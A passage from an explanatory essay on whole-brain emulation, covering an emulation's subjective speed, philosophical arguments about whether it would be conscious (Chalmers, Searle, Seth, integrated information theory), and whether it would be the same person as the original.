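Conversation would get difficult at much lower speeds. To an emulation running at five times human speed, a biological friend talking at 150 words a minute would seem to say only 30, in a voice more than two octaves too deep. Software could correct the pitch but not the slowness. At 100 times, a ten-second answer would seem to take 17 minutes, so the two would probably write to each other instead. At 1,000 times, waiting a week for a reply would feel like 19 years.

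An emulation running at 1/65 of human speed would experience a week in the outside world as about two and a half hours, and would find speech too fast to understand unless someone slowed it down.

For an emulation running at five times human speed, the computer would have to produce five seconds of sights, sounds and touch every second. A virtual world that normally updates 60 times a second would have to update 300 times a second. A robot body would be harder to use, because gravity would stay the same. Falling objects would seem to the emulation to accelerate at 1/25 of the usual rate, and the robot's arms might respond too slowly for movements the person had learned in a human body.

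An emulation could slow down to human speed to talk to its family, but this wouldn't save money in djbinder's example. The chips would still have to hold all its synapses, so running it would still cost $40,000 an hour. Each hour the emulation experienced at human speed would therefore cost five times as much as one at full speed.

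## Would an emulation be conscious?

Nobody knows whether an emulation would be conscious. If experience depends on the processes in a brain, an accurate emulation would be conscious. If it depends on living tissue, or on how the hardware is physically connected, an emulation on ordinary computers probably wouldn't be.

Whether an emulation behaves like the person it copies, whether it thinks, and whether it feels anything are three separate questions. Researchers could test the first by comparing the emulation with the original. The second is whether it really reasons, remembers and plans. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that computers can be conscious but accepts that a good enough simulation of intelligence may count as intelligence, because intelligence depends mostly on what a system does. The third is whether the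 emulation is conscious in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's sense, in which a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature.

Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ*, on Cold Takes, gives the example of an emulated person who puts a hand on a virtual stove. Signals for a burn reach the emulated brain, which makes the virtual body cry "Ow!" and pull the hand away. People can agree about all of that and still disagree about whether the emulated person felt pain. An employer might not need to know, but someone who hopes to live on as an emulation does, because they would not survive as an emulation that felt nothing.

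### Functionalism

Functionalists think something is a mental state because of what it does, whatever it is made of. On this view, pain is the state that injuries cause and that makes people wince, worry and want it to stop. Computational functionalists add that the right computation is enough for a mental state, so a computer running the right program would be in pain.

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers describes more exactly what has to be the same, which is the system's functional organisation. This consists of the system's parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which those states depend on earlier states and on inputs. Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation requires much the same thing. A functionalist should therefore expect an emulation to be conscious if it copies the brain in enough detail. This doesn't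 follow for a chatbot that imitates someone's conversation, because its inner workings are different.

Critics say functionalism implies that too many things are conscious. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China organised so that each person did the job of a neuron, and found it bizarre that the group would have a mind. Chalmers replies that it seems just as strange for 100 billion brain cells to have one, though they do. His reply is a fair answer to Block's intuition, but it gives no reason to believe functionalism.

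### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers's main reason is a thought experiment. Surgeons replace a man's neurons, one by one, with silicon chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. At the end his whole brain is silicon, and he behaves as he always has. (Some people also see gradual replacement as a way to survive, which is a separate question.) The argument, which Chalmers calls "fading qualia" after the philosophical term for the felt qualities of experience, goes like this:

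1. Suppose that the silicon brain has no experience, although it has the same functional organisation as the original.
2. Between the two brains there is a series of mixed brains, each with one more chip than the last, and all with the same organisation and behaviour.
3. Somewhere in the series, experience must either stop suddenly or fade.
4. If it stops suddenly, replacing a single neuron can switch off a whole field of vision. No known law of nature has jumps like that.
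5. If it fades, a man halfway along sees faint pink where he used to see bright red. But he still says, and on a functional account of belief still believes, that the red is vivid. He is rational and paying attention, yet completely wrong about his own experience.
6. Both outcomes are very implausible, so the silicon brain is probably conscious.

Even if this argument works, the silicon brain might have different experiences, such as seeing blue where the man saw red. Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument addresses this possibility. If replacing the whole brain turns red into blue, and surgeons replace it a tenth at a time, at least one step must cause a change large enough to notice. Surgeons could build a silicon copy of the tenth replaced in that step, install it beside the original tissue, and add a switch. Flipping the switch repeatedly would make an apple look red, then blue, then red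 again. But the man's functional organisation would stay the same throughout, so he would never notice or say anything. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading, although Mogensen reports in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025) that Chalmers now considers the fading argument stronger.

If the arguments succeed, it is a law of nature in our world that any two systems with the same fine-grained organisation have the same experiences. The arguments don't show that experience is nothing more than function, and Chalmers says the law is compatible with some forms of dualism. They also don't show that anyone can build a silicon brain with the same organisation, or that a particular emulation has it. For example, the law wouldn't cover a frozen emulation, because the emulation couldn't learn and the original could. It might still be conscious, as H.M. was after his brain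 surgery.

The arguments also don't yet cover emulation, because they give each neuron its own chip and no planned emulation does. In the earlier cost estimate, each chip handled about 4.3 million neurons. To fill this gap, Chalmers imagines tiny people in place of the neurons, who gradually take over each other's jobs and keep written records, until one person does all the work. He says that if the pattern of cause and effect among the records is the same as in the brain, the experience is the same too. This is a stronger claim than the one about chips, and some people accept only the claim about chips.

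### Objections to the replacement argument

Some philosophers accept what Chalmers finds implausible. John Searle imagined a patient whose experience shrinks as doctors put chips in his brain. When they hold up a red object, the patient wants to shout that he is going blind, but hears his own voice say that he sees red. Chalmers replies that the patient's horror would be a new belief, and that none of the changes in his brain could produce one. This reply works against Searle's version, but not against one in which the patient notices nothing.

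Block argues that Chalmers assumes what he needs to prove. If experience depends on biology, the man whose brain is half replaced is failing at introspection, however well the rest of him works. Calling him healthy because his functions are normal takes functionalism for granted. People also miss large changes in what they see. Chalmers limits his claim to people who are rational and paying attention, but all the evidence about such people comes from ordinary brains.

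Mogensen tries to avoid both sudden stopping and fading. He supposes that an experience is a particular brain-wide pattern of activity in neural tissue, as water is H₂O and not just any clear liquid. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is still *brain* activity. Halfway along, there would be no definite answer to whether the man was having his original vivid experience, and he wouldn't be having a dimmer one. So he would never be definitely wrong about a faded experience, and replacing any single neuron wouldn't suddenly end his experience. This view requires accepting that there may be no fact about whether someone is conscious at all, which many people find hard to make sense of. Because Mogensen assumes a biological theory of experience, his reply shows how its supporters could resist Chalmers but gives nobody else a reason to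 accept the theory.

The most practical objection is that no chip could do everything a neuron does. Nitric oxide, one of the brain's chemical signals, passes through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it in a huge number of places. Some neurons seem to fire partly to keep harmful metabolic waste from building up. Seth concludes that only another neuron could replace a neuron perfectly, and that the argument therefore fails at the start.

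This objection works well against the surgery but is weaker against emulation, because an emulation doesn't have to fit into living tissue and can model nitric oxide along with everything else. If a model's errors were smaller than the brain's own noise, it would be odd if those errors removed experience. If nobody can make the errors that small, the emulation may not behave like the person either, and we would detect that with ordinary tests.

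### Is a simulated brain like a simulated storm?

Searle's best-known argument is the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese notes by following a rulebook for manipulating the symbols. His answers are perfect, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle thought computers also manipulate symbols without understanding them, and that even a program simulating every neuron of a Chinese speaker wouldn't understand Chinese. In his view, brains produce minds through their causal powers, as stomachs digest food through theirs, and a program lacks those powers of the brain.

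Functionalists usually reply that the man is only one part of the system. Nobody expects a single neuron to understand Chinese, so the man's ignorance doesn't show that the whole system lacks understanding. Chalmers similarly argues that any experience would belong to the system, not to the person who keeps all the written records.

Seth's 2026 essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* applies the point about causal powers to emulation. A simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, and a simulated stomach doesn't digest anything. Seth argues that a simulation produces the real thing only when the real thing is itself a computation, so anyone who expects a brain simulation to be conscious has already assumed computational functionalism.

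But some things do survive simulation. *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, an online reply, gives the counterexample of a calculator, since a simulated calculator really does add numbers. The question is whether consciousness is more like wetness or addition, and the storm example doesn't settle it. Seth is right that emulation depends on an assumption here. Chalmers's thought experiment is meant to justify that assumption, which is why so much of the dispute is about the replaced neurons.

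Seth also sees a contradiction in wanting a very detailed brain model. He argues that if the fine biological detail matters, that suggests something other than computation matters. This doesn't follow, because a modeller may need the details of ion channels just to predict when a neuron will fire, as a weather forecaster needs fine measurements to predict rain. Needing that detail means the calculation is complicated, but it doesn't settle whether calculation is enough for consciousness.

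### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT) most clearly implies that an emulation on an ordinary computer would not be conscious. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed it by starting from features that he takes every experience to have, such as being unified, and working out what a physical system would need in order to have them. The theory uses a quantity called Φ (phi) to measure how much a system's parts affect one another as a single whole.

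If two switches each copy the other's last position, each one's future depends on the other, so separating them destroys something. If the first switch instead copies an outside signal and the second copies the first, influence runs only one way. The pair then doesn't act as a whole, and its Φ is zero. The same is true of any network, however large, in which signals never loop back.

Consciousness depends on the physical machine, not the program it runs. A brain has dense loops of neurons acting on one another. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a computer would probably break down into many small parts with little causal structure of their own, whatever software it ran. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, conclude that a computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience "next to nothing". *On the utility of toy models for theories of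 consciousness* (2025) gives a worked example in which a standard computer simulates a small integrated system but has a completely different causal structure.

On this theory, the chips in Chalmers's thought experiment might preserve experience, since each could have the same physical connections as the neuron it replaced. Experience would disappear later, when engineers moved the work of many chips onto a few shared processors, though the emulation's behaviour needn't change. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three small networks that behave the same way and go through equivalent sequences of internal states but, according to the theory, are not equivalent in experience.

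Functionalists object that integrated information theory (IIT) is impossible to test. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains that a network without feedback loops can reproduce any pattern of inputs and outputs. Such a network could give the same answers as a conscious person in every experiment, yet IIT would count it as unconscious. Experiments on consciousness rely on what people say and do, so none could show that IIT was right about the network.

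The objection is serious, but it is also a problem for supporters of emulation. If they think that an emulation would be conscious and a perfect imitator might not be, they too believe that inner workings matter in ways that behaviour doesn't reveal. Defenders of IIT answer that we should judge the theory by how well it explains human consciousness. Even if it did that well, we still wouldn't know whether a computer needs the loops or the functions for consciousness, because human brains have both.

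### Does consciousness require a living body?

Seth himself thinks that only living things can be conscious, though not all of them need be. He starts with a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors, and what we perceive is its best guess. Its most important predictions are about the body, because keeping heart rate and blood oxygen in the right range keeps us alive. Moods and emotions, which feel good or bad, reflect how well that is going. The work of staying alive extends down to each cell, which constantly rebuilds itself. Seth sees no level at which the mind's software stops and its hardware begins, so he concludes that experience probably depends on life.

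Most of this could be true of an emulation with a simulated body. Its brain would predict and regulate a simulated heartbeat, and functionalists would say that this is what fear or calm consists of. Seth's case against emulation therefore depends on the last step, about cells. A functionalist can agree that metabolism affects how neurons signal, and include those effects in the model. Seth needs the further claim that metabolism contributes something to experience besides its effects on the brain's activity. He offers suggestive connections to support it, but says that he has no knock-down argument and that his is a minority view.

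Seth points out that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive. But all of those things also have nervous systems that do similar jobs, so the examples can't show whether life or brain function matters. Kleiner adds in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. If so, engineers might be able to build some of them into machines.

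### The Copernican argument

In 2026 two philosophers proposed a new argument that consciousness doesn't need our kind of flesh and blood. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, argue from three premises:

- The universe has produced, or will produce, at least a thousand species that pursue complex goals, communicate and cooperate about as well as humans do. This requires only one technological civilisation per billion galaxies, far below most scientists' estimates.
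- These species differ substantially in what they are made of. Even with the elements that life on Earth uses, there are about 10⁵⁴ possible sets of amino acids, and life elsewhere might use sulphuric acid in place of water.
- Some of the species with different chemistry are conscious.

The third premise comes from an analogy with astronomy. Copernicus argued that the Earth isn't at the centre of the universe, and astronomers now assume that we don't occupy a special place unless they find evidence that we do. Pober and Schwitzgebel make the same assumption about minds. If only 2% of those thousand species were conscious, we would be strikingly lucky to be among them. They suppose that at least 20%, or 200, are conscious, and think it unlikely that all 200 share our chemistry.

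This is a good argument against the idea that only Earth's biochemistry can produce experience, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that an emulation would be conscious, because all of the imagined aliens are alive. Seth, who doesn't insist on carbon, could accept them all as conscious. Pober and Schwitzgebel also agree with the critics of neuron replacement that silicon probably can't copy everything neurons do, and they allow that *humanlike* consciousness may need something very like a human brain. If so, an emulation might be conscious but have experiences that aren't much like the original person's.

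Until someone gives a reason to think today's computer chips can support consciousness, Pober would assume they can't. Schwitzgebel instead thinks that once we accept that other materials can support it, we need a reason to exclude silicon.

### Can a mind be copied and reset?

Belrose, who used to research the inner workings of AI systems, argues in *AIs are not people* (2026) that programs can't be conscious because people can copy, reset and repeat them endlessly. A living thing, Belrose says, grows by itself, can't be paused or restored from a backup, and is changed by each experience in a way that nothing can fully undo. Belrose is writing about AI, but an emulation is also software and could be copied in the same way.

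Belrose's argument is partly wrong about humans. Surgeons come close to pausing a person when they cool a patient until brain activity stops, and nobody thinks this shows that the patient was never conscious. Emulation can work only if a scan captures what matters in a human brain, and in that case humans can be copied too. Belrose could answer that the scan would miss something essential, but then the reason to doubt that the emulation is conscious would be whatever the scan missed, not the fact that it can be copied.

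It is also hard to see how the mere possibility of copying could affect what something feels. Suppose engineers ran an emulation on a computer that destroyed its own memory whenever anyone tried to read it. Nobody could copy that emulation, but its moment-to-moment activity would be the same as on an ordinary computer. If it felt nothing on the ordinary computer, preventing copying wouldn't give it feelings.

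Belrose also argues that only a being that developed by itself has real consciousness, just as only its history distinguishes a genuine banknote from a perfect forgery. But a banknote's history matters because people have agreed on who may print money, and consciousness doesn't seem to depend on an agreement. Chalmers finds it implausible that two physically identical people could have different experiences because of where they were born, since the distant past would have to affect present experience without leaving any trace in the brain. An emulation also has a history of the relevant kind, because its structure comes from a brain that grew and learned in the ordinary way.

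### Would the type of chip or the speed matter?

The theories disagree most clearly about hardware. The table shows what each implies for an emulation that behaves just like the person.

| View | On ordinary chips | On chips physically connected like a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Computational functionalism | Conscious, if detailed enough | The same |
| Integrated information theory | Almost no consciousness | Could be as conscious as a person |
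| Seth's biological view | Not conscious | More plausible, but it would probably have to be alive |
| Belrose's view | Not conscious | Not conscious if people can still program and copy it |

Not all hardware called "neuromorphic" would meet IIT's requirements for consciousness. SpiNNaker, for example, uses digital processors that each simulate many neurons, so its physical connections don't match the brain's. Some experimental chips use continuous voltages and depend on the peculiarities of the individual device, which makes them more like brains but also harder to copy exactly. If IIT is right, people who want to be emulated have a strong reason to pay for special hardware, but no way to check afterwards that the emulation is conscious.

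Seth thinks speed matters because living processes happen in physical time. An algorithm is only a sequence of steps, so it is the same computation whether they are a microsecond or a million years apart. A computational functionalist has to accept that an emulation computing one step every century could still be enjoying a piece of music. Seth thinks this view misses the way experience flows.

However, Mogensen cites research suggesting that ordinary consciousness could be less continuous than it seems, consisting of separate frames with gaps that nobody notices. For the less extreme speeds discussed earlier, Chalmers admits a small loophole in the switching experiment. Surgeons couldn't connect a circuit running at five times human speed to a brain running at normal speed without first slowing the circuit down, so the experiment can't rule out that a change of speed alone changes experience.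 He thinks it would be arbitrary if speed did this when nothing else could. That seems right for an emulation whose parts all speed up together, since every event inside it keeps the same timing relative to the others.

### Could we just ask it?

An emulation of a woman who believes she is conscious would say that it was conscious. It would describe the taste of coffee as she does, and be as offended as she would be if anyone doubted it. This is weak evidence, because the emulation would say the same things whether or not it felt anything. In terms of probability:

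odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if conscious ÷ chance of the report if not)

The chance that a faithful copy would say it is conscious is close to 100% if it is conscious and close to 100% if it isn't, so the ratio of the two is about 1. Someone who thought the odds were even before asking the copy should still think so afterwards. Chalmers sees the same problem in his own thought experiment and says there is no point in performing it, because we already know that the subject will report no change.

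If a patient noticed nothing during gradual replacement of their brain, that wouldn't settle whether an emulation would be conscious either. Gubrud, a critic of uploading, points out that someone whose brain cells all died in an instant wouldn't notice anything.

Karnofsky draws a stronger conclusion from the emulation's insistence that it is conscious. He argues that people say they are conscious because of how their brains process information, not what their brains are made of. An emulation that processes information in the same way has the same grounds for its belief, so he sees no rational basis for trusting his own belief and doubting his copy's. This is a real argument for functionalism, but the emulation's words add nothing to it, since he could make it before anyone switched the emulation on. His opponents would reply that the same words can have different causes, just as a recording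 can sound identical to the original scream. An emulation is far more than a recording, but they think it also lacks what caused the scream.

A denial would be more informative. If an emulation said everything had gone dark, or a patient with a replaced piece of visual cortex said the left side of the world looked grey, engineers would know they had failed to copy something that affects what people say. They could fix such faults until the complaints stopped, but they wouldn't know whether they had restored the experience or only the reports. Brain measurements can't yet settle that. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a researcher at the McGovern Institute, says that we have no theory of consciousness good enough to make us trust any measurement of it, and that even one that worked for human brains might not work for machines.

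## Would the emulation be the person who was scanned?

Philosophers disagree about whether an emulation would be the same person as the original. If a person continues wherever her memories and character do, she could survive a destructive scan. If a person is a living animal or a particular brain, the scan kills her, and the emulation is a new person with her memories.

The question remains even if the emulation is conscious and perfectly accurate, because something can be exactly like a person without being that person. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If someone killed Chalmers, the twin's survival wouldn't keep him alive.

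A person can also change so much that she hardly resembles her earlier self. A woman of eighty may remember nothing of being ten, but she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered being ten. Many theories use overlapping chains of memory like this one to explain why she is still the same person.

### Four cases

Suppose a woman called Nora wants a computer to run an emulation of her. It could happen in several ways:

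1. Technicians scan her brain destructively, and a computer runs one emulation.
2. A scanner records her brain without harming her, so she and the emulation both exist.
3. Technicians scan her brain destructively, and two computers each run an emulation.
4. Tiny devices gradually replace her neurons over several months, each doing the job of the neuron it replaces, until no biological neurons remain.

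Nobody knows how to scan a living brain in enough detail or how to replace its neurons, but imagining these cases helps test the theories. Once the first emulation worked, running a second would be easy, since it would only take another copy of the file and another computer.

| Theory | Destructive scan, one emulation | Original stays alive | Destructive scan, two emulations | Gradual replacement |
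|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity, with no branching allowed | Nora survives | Taken strictly, she survives as neither | She survives as neither | She survives |
| Biological view | She dies | She survives in her own body only | She dies | She survives if her body stays alive |
| Closest continuer | She survives | She survives in her own body only | A tie, so probably neither | She survives |
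| Continuous physical realisation | She dies | She survives in her own body only | She dies | Disputed |
| Branching identity | She survives | She survives as both | She survives as both | She survives |

### Memory, character and the trouble with copies

On psychological views, Nora survives if a later person's memories, intentions and character are caused in the right way by hers. Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* describes a narrow version, which requires the same continuing brain to carry them forward, and a wide version, which allows any cause. A scan and a data file qualify only on the wide version, so people who expect to survive a destructive scan have to rely on it.

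The wide version runs into trouble with copies. Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, points out that if one emulation is Nora, a second one from the same scan has an equal claim to be her. But emulations A and B in separate computers are two people, and one person can't be two:

If Nora = A and Nora = B, then A = B.

The usual solution is to add a rule against branching, so that Nora survives only if exactly one later person continues her psychology. Olson finds this arbitrary, since starting a second computer does nothing to the emulation in the first. The rule also implies that if someone secretly scanned your brain without harming it and ran an emulation of you, you would cease to exist, because two people would then be continuous with you. A new person with your memories would have your body.

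Closest-continuer views avoid this result. On these views, Nora is whichever later person is most closely related to her, which means the biological woman if she is still alive and the emulation if she isn't. But then whether the emulation is Nora depends on events that don't affect it. If it wakes up in Oslo while the original lies unconscious in a hospital in Rome, it is Nora only if the woman in Rome dies, even if nobody in Oslo ever hears about her.

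Some supporters of emulation say that a person is really a pattern, which can exist in a brain or a computer as a novel can exist in many copies. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that people could survive as emulations only if minds were abstract objects like this, and that one person could then have many instances. Olson replies that patterns, such as the text of *Moby-Dick*, don't do anything, whereas Nora falls asleep and changes her mind. A particular copy of a pattern can change, but if Nora is one particular copy, we still can't explain how she could move to another.

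### Is a person a living animal?

Olson thinks that people are material things, most likely animals. Nora was once an embryo of a few dozen cells, and no computer ever was. An animal can replace nearly all its matter over the years, but it can't replace everything at once and still be the same animal. Olson thinks you can't send a person by telegraph any more than you can send a dog. Whether or not the scan destroys the animal, the animal doesn't end up in the computer.

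The biological view has an advantage over the psychological ones because its answer is simple. None of the emulations is Nora, however many anyone runs. The view has more trouble with a case in which surgeons keep Nora's brain working normally but destroy the rest of her body. Her thoughts would continue, and Weber finds it hard to deny that she would still exist, although most of the animal would be gone. Some defenders of the view answer that the animal would survive too, in a very reduced form.

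Other philosophers conclude that Nora survives only if the physical system that supports her mind continues. Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider object to emulation partly because the person would have to jump from her brain to the computer without passing through the space between. In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2015) quote this argument and reply that minds have no location, so nothing needs to travel. That reply works only if Nora isn't a physical object. If she is her brain, she has a location, and a destructive scan cuts her into slices.

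### Can one person become two?

Wiley and Koene recommend branching identity, a theory that Michael Cerullo has also defended. On this theory, one person can have several later selves. Each has an equal claim to the original person's past, but they aren't the same person as each other. Nora would survive in all four cases, and in two of them she would survive as two people.

The theory is hardest to accept when the original is still alive. The emulation remembers lying down in the scanner and waking up in a computer, so it thinks the procedure worked. The biological woman remembers lying down and getting up again, so she thinks it failed. Most people side with her. An essay from Carboncopies objects that this lets one of them overrule the other when both are equally convinced. But the biological woman can also point out that her brain never stopped working, and the theories disagree about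 whether that should count.

Supporters of branching also point to patients in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the halves of the brain. In some experiments, each half seems to have its own awareness. Philosophers disagree about what happens to the patient's identity, and both halves are still the original tissue, unlike an emulation.

Olson's equation is also a problem for branching identity. If Nora is literally the same person as A and as B, then A and B are the same person. One possible reply is that there were two people all along, sharing one body until the scan. This is logically consistent, but it means that the number of people in Nora's chair today depends on how many emulations someone will run next year. Another is that A and B both continue Nora without being identical to her, which is close to what the philosopher Derek Parfit thought.

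### Parfit's argument that identity isn't what matters

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that people have been worrying about the wrong thing. Applied to Nora, his argument goes like this:

1. Nora could survive with half her brain, as some epilepsy patients do after surgeons remove the other half. She would also survive if surgeons moved the remaining half to a new body.
2. Suppose surgeons instead move each half to a different body, and two people wake up. Each of them is related to Nora in the same way as the single survivor was.
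3. She can't be both of them, because they are two people, and nothing makes her one rather than the other. So she is neither.
4. Whether a later person gives her what matters in survival depends only on how that person is related to her. It can't depend on whether another such person exists somewhere else.
5. She therefore has everything that matters, twice over, although neither person is her. So identity isn't what matters.

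According to Parfit, what matters is the continuation of someone's memories, intentions and character, which he called relation R. If he is right, Nora needn't worry about a technician accidentally starting a second emulation. If one emulation would be as good for her as ordinary survival, having two couldn't be as bad as death.

But the argument doesn't show that one emulation *would* be as good as survival. In the surgery, living brain tissue carries her memories into each new body, whereas after a destructive scan only data remains. To apply the argument to a scan, we must also assume that memories can pass through a file as well as through living tissue. Parfit accepted this because he thought it didn't matter what caused the memories to carry over. Someone else could accept all five steps and still think that what matters in survival requires a continuing brain.

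Olson tests whether an emulation would give him everything that matters in survival. He imagines that kidnappers scan him harmlessly, run an emulation of him, and let him choose which of the two they will torture. If the emulation did give him everything that matters, he should be indifferent, even if he were completely selfish. But he would much rather they tortured the emulation, and he doubts that he is unusual.

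Parfit's fourth premise, that what matters can't depend on who else exists, strengthens this example. If that is right, the emulation can't start to matter to Olson just because his body has died. So if he has no selfish reason to care about it while he is alive, a destructive scan wouldn't give him what matters either. Olson says none of Parfit's many critics has questioned that premise. But he admits he isn't very confident in his own reactions, which could simply be habits from a world in which our future selves have always had our bodies.

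### Chalmers's two arguments

Chalmers sets out an argument on each side. The pessimistic one starts with a scan that leaves Nora alive:

1. If Nora is still alive after the scan, the emulation isn't Nora.
2. If the emulation isn't Nora when she is alive, it isn't Nora when the scan destroys her brain.
3. So after a destructive scan, the emulation isn't Nora.

The optimistic one starts with gradual replacement:

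1. If surgeons replace 1% of Nora's brain each month for 100 months, she survives.
2. If she survives gradual replacement, she also survives if they replace the whole brain at once and destroy the original.
3. So she survives instant destructive uploading.

Both starting points are easy to believe. It seems natural that a woman who gets up from the scanner and goes home is Nora, and that the emulation is someone else. It is also hard to see how replacing 1% of her brain could kill her. If 1% seems like a lot, surgeons could replace one neuron at a time. If losing a single neuron could end her life, then the ordinary death of neurons might be killing all of us without our noticing. Chalmers adds that she could stay awake throughout, so that her stream of consciousness would never break. (This assumes that the replacements preserve experience, as his separate argument about consciousness is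 meant to show.)

In each argument, the second premise extends the verdict on an easy case to a destructive scan. The pessimist assumes that whether the original lives doesn't affect whether the emulation is the same person. The optimist assumes that speed doesn't matter, since a process taking months could be shortened to hours, then minutes, then seconds. If both assumptions are true, the verdicts on the two easy cases contradict each other, so at least one of the four premises must be false.

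Chalmers thinks the optimist should reject the idea that the emulation can't be Nora while the original is alive, and say that she survives as both. He thinks the pessimist should reject the idea that speed doesn't matter, and say that the intermediate stages preserve her identity. Many people think this way about the ship of Theseus. They consider it the same ship after its crew has replaced every plank over many years, but consider a duplicate built from scratch a new ship. Chalmers leans towards optimism but says he would hesitate before a destructive scan.

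A real destructive scan would also leave a gap in Nora's mental activity, since her brain might be stored for decades before a computer ran the emulation. The gap alone probably wouldn't stop the emulation from being Nora, because the cooled surgical patients mentioned earlier wake up as themselves. However, those patients still have the same brain, which the emulation would not.

### Is gradual replacement safer than a scan?

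Chalmers calls gradual replacement the safest method and is fairly confident that people would survive it. Wiley and Koene argue that preferring it to scan-and-copy makes no sense. They imagine that both methods produce artificial brains identical down to the atom, then link the two through a third method, in which devices replace all of Nora's neurons at once.

Wiley and Koene first compare the scan with instant replacement. The obvious difference is distance, since the scan might produce a new brain across the room. But an artificial neuron can't occupy the same space as the biological one it replaces, so it would sit 10 to 100 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) away. Over 86 billion neurons, those jumps add up to 860 to 8,600 kilometres. They ask why a few metres would kill Nora if she can survive that. Any maximum distance would be arbitrary. It would be just as strange if she faded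 out with distance, so that a brain built one metre away was 80% Nora and an identical one built two metres away was 50% Nora.

Wiley and Koene then compare instant and gradual replacement, which differ only in speed. Even gradual replacement would be fast. Finishing in 100 days would mean replacing about 10,000 neurons a second, and finishing in one day would mean replacing about a million a second. A maximum safe speed seems as arbitrary as a maximum distance, and nobody could tell by measuring the finished brain whether the surgeons had exceeded it. Wiley and Koene conclude that Nora survives both methods or neither, and think she survives both.

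Weber replies that speed matters for ordinary objects. Your car is still the same car if mechanics replace its parts one by one over twenty years, but not if they throw everything away and build the same model from new parts overnight. He explains this with "immanent causation", in which a thing's earlier state causes its later state. Most of what your old car is like tomorrow depends on what it is like today.

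He illustrates the idea with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part needs three units of time to become an established part of the whole. The slower the replacement, the more of the object's next state comes from established parts:

| Parts replaced per unit of time | Established parts, once replacement is under way |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97 of 100 |
| 5 | 85 of 100 |
| 10 | 70 of 100 |
| All at once | 0 of 100 |

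On this account, Nora keeps the same brain through gradual replacement as its material slowly changes, while a scan destroys her brain and creates another. If her survival depends on her brain continuing to exist, she survives only the gradual method.

Weber shows that it can be reasonable to prefer gradual replacement, which is all he claims. But on his account, it would be hard to know whether a given procedure was slow enough. Suppose surgeons replace a million of Nora's neurons a second. If an artificial neuron becomes established after an hour, about 96% of her neurons are established at any time. If it takes a day, none of the artificial neurons is established by the time the last biological one is replaced. Nobody knows how to measure this time, or even whether it is a real property of brains. Weber accepts that there may be borderline cases with no definite answer about whether someone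 has survived.

The comparison with cars has another weakness. Whether a rebuilt car is "the same car" may depend only on how we use the words, and the owner can drive it either way. But Nora wants to know whether she will wake up, and a decision about words can't settle that. Corabi and Schneider are pessimistic about gradual replacement too.

Gradual replacement also doesn't completely avoid the problem of copies. Wiley and Koene point out that devices could learn to do what the neurons do without destroying them, which would leave Nora with both a working biological brain and an artificial one.

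Gradual replacement would still be risky surgery. It would require putting billions of devices into a living brain, and a fault halfway through could kill Nora whichever theory of personal identity is correct. Wiley and Koene's argument, like Chalmers's argument about consciousness, is about a brain with a separate device for each neuron, so someone could accept it and still doubt that Nora would survive on ordinary chips in a data centre.

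### How much error would be too much?

No real emulation would be perfect, but psychological views allow some error, because people survive even though they forget things and change all the time. Wiley and Koene note that even when surgeons remove half of a patient's brain, the family says the patient survived, not that half of her did. One version of branching identity therefore requires the emulation to have at least half of the original's psychological structure. But nobody knows how to measure half of a mind, and losing half of one's memories is very different from losing half of one's kindness.

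On the psychological views, the source of a memory matters as well as its accuracy. If the scan misses some of Nora's synapses and engineers fill the gaps with typical values from other people's brains, those values didn't come from her, even if they happen to match what she had.

The other theories treat errors differently:

- On the biological view, accuracy is irrelevant. A perfect emulation isn't Nora, while a woman with severe dementia in Nora's body is.
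- If the same physical system has to continue, mistakes during gradual replacement are like brain injuries, which people can survive. Improving a destructive scan doesn't help.
- On closest-continuer views, a rather poor emulation might be Nora if nothing better exists. If engineers later made a more accurate one from the same scan, it might have the stronger claim.

Even a perfect emulation would soon differ from a living original. Cold Takes describes digital copies that start out thinking like the people they came from and then become different as their lives diverge. Running at five times human speed would speed this up, because the emulation would live through five years for each year the biological Nora lived.

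Whether the emulation would be the same person matters to anyone who thinks of it as a backup. Suppose a harmless scanner records Nora on Monday and she dies in an accident on Friday. The emulation remembers nothing after the scan. We could say that Nora has lost four days of memory, as she might after a concussion, or that the woman who lived through those days is dead and the emulation continues only the Nora of Monday. The difference may not seem to matter much over four days, but if she had died forty years after the scan, few people would describe her death as a loss of memory.

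People who think they could survive as emulations disagree about whether deleting a copy is acceptable. Some believe each copy immediately becomes a separate person, so deleting it is killing someone. Others think people consist mainly of their memories, so deleting a copy may sometimes be acceptable if the memories survive elsewhere.

### What do people believe?

In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) asked people who work on preserving human bodies and brains for possible revival whether emulation would really revive a preserved person. They invited 46 people between April and June 2025, and 22 replied. The researchers told respondents to imagine an emulation done as well as possible, on brain-like hardware if necessary.

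| Would emulation be revival and continue the person's experience? | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect that it would | 13 (59%) |
| Lean towards yes | 3 (14%) |
| Unsure | 1 (5%) |
| Lean towards no | 1 (5%) |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not | 4 (18%) |

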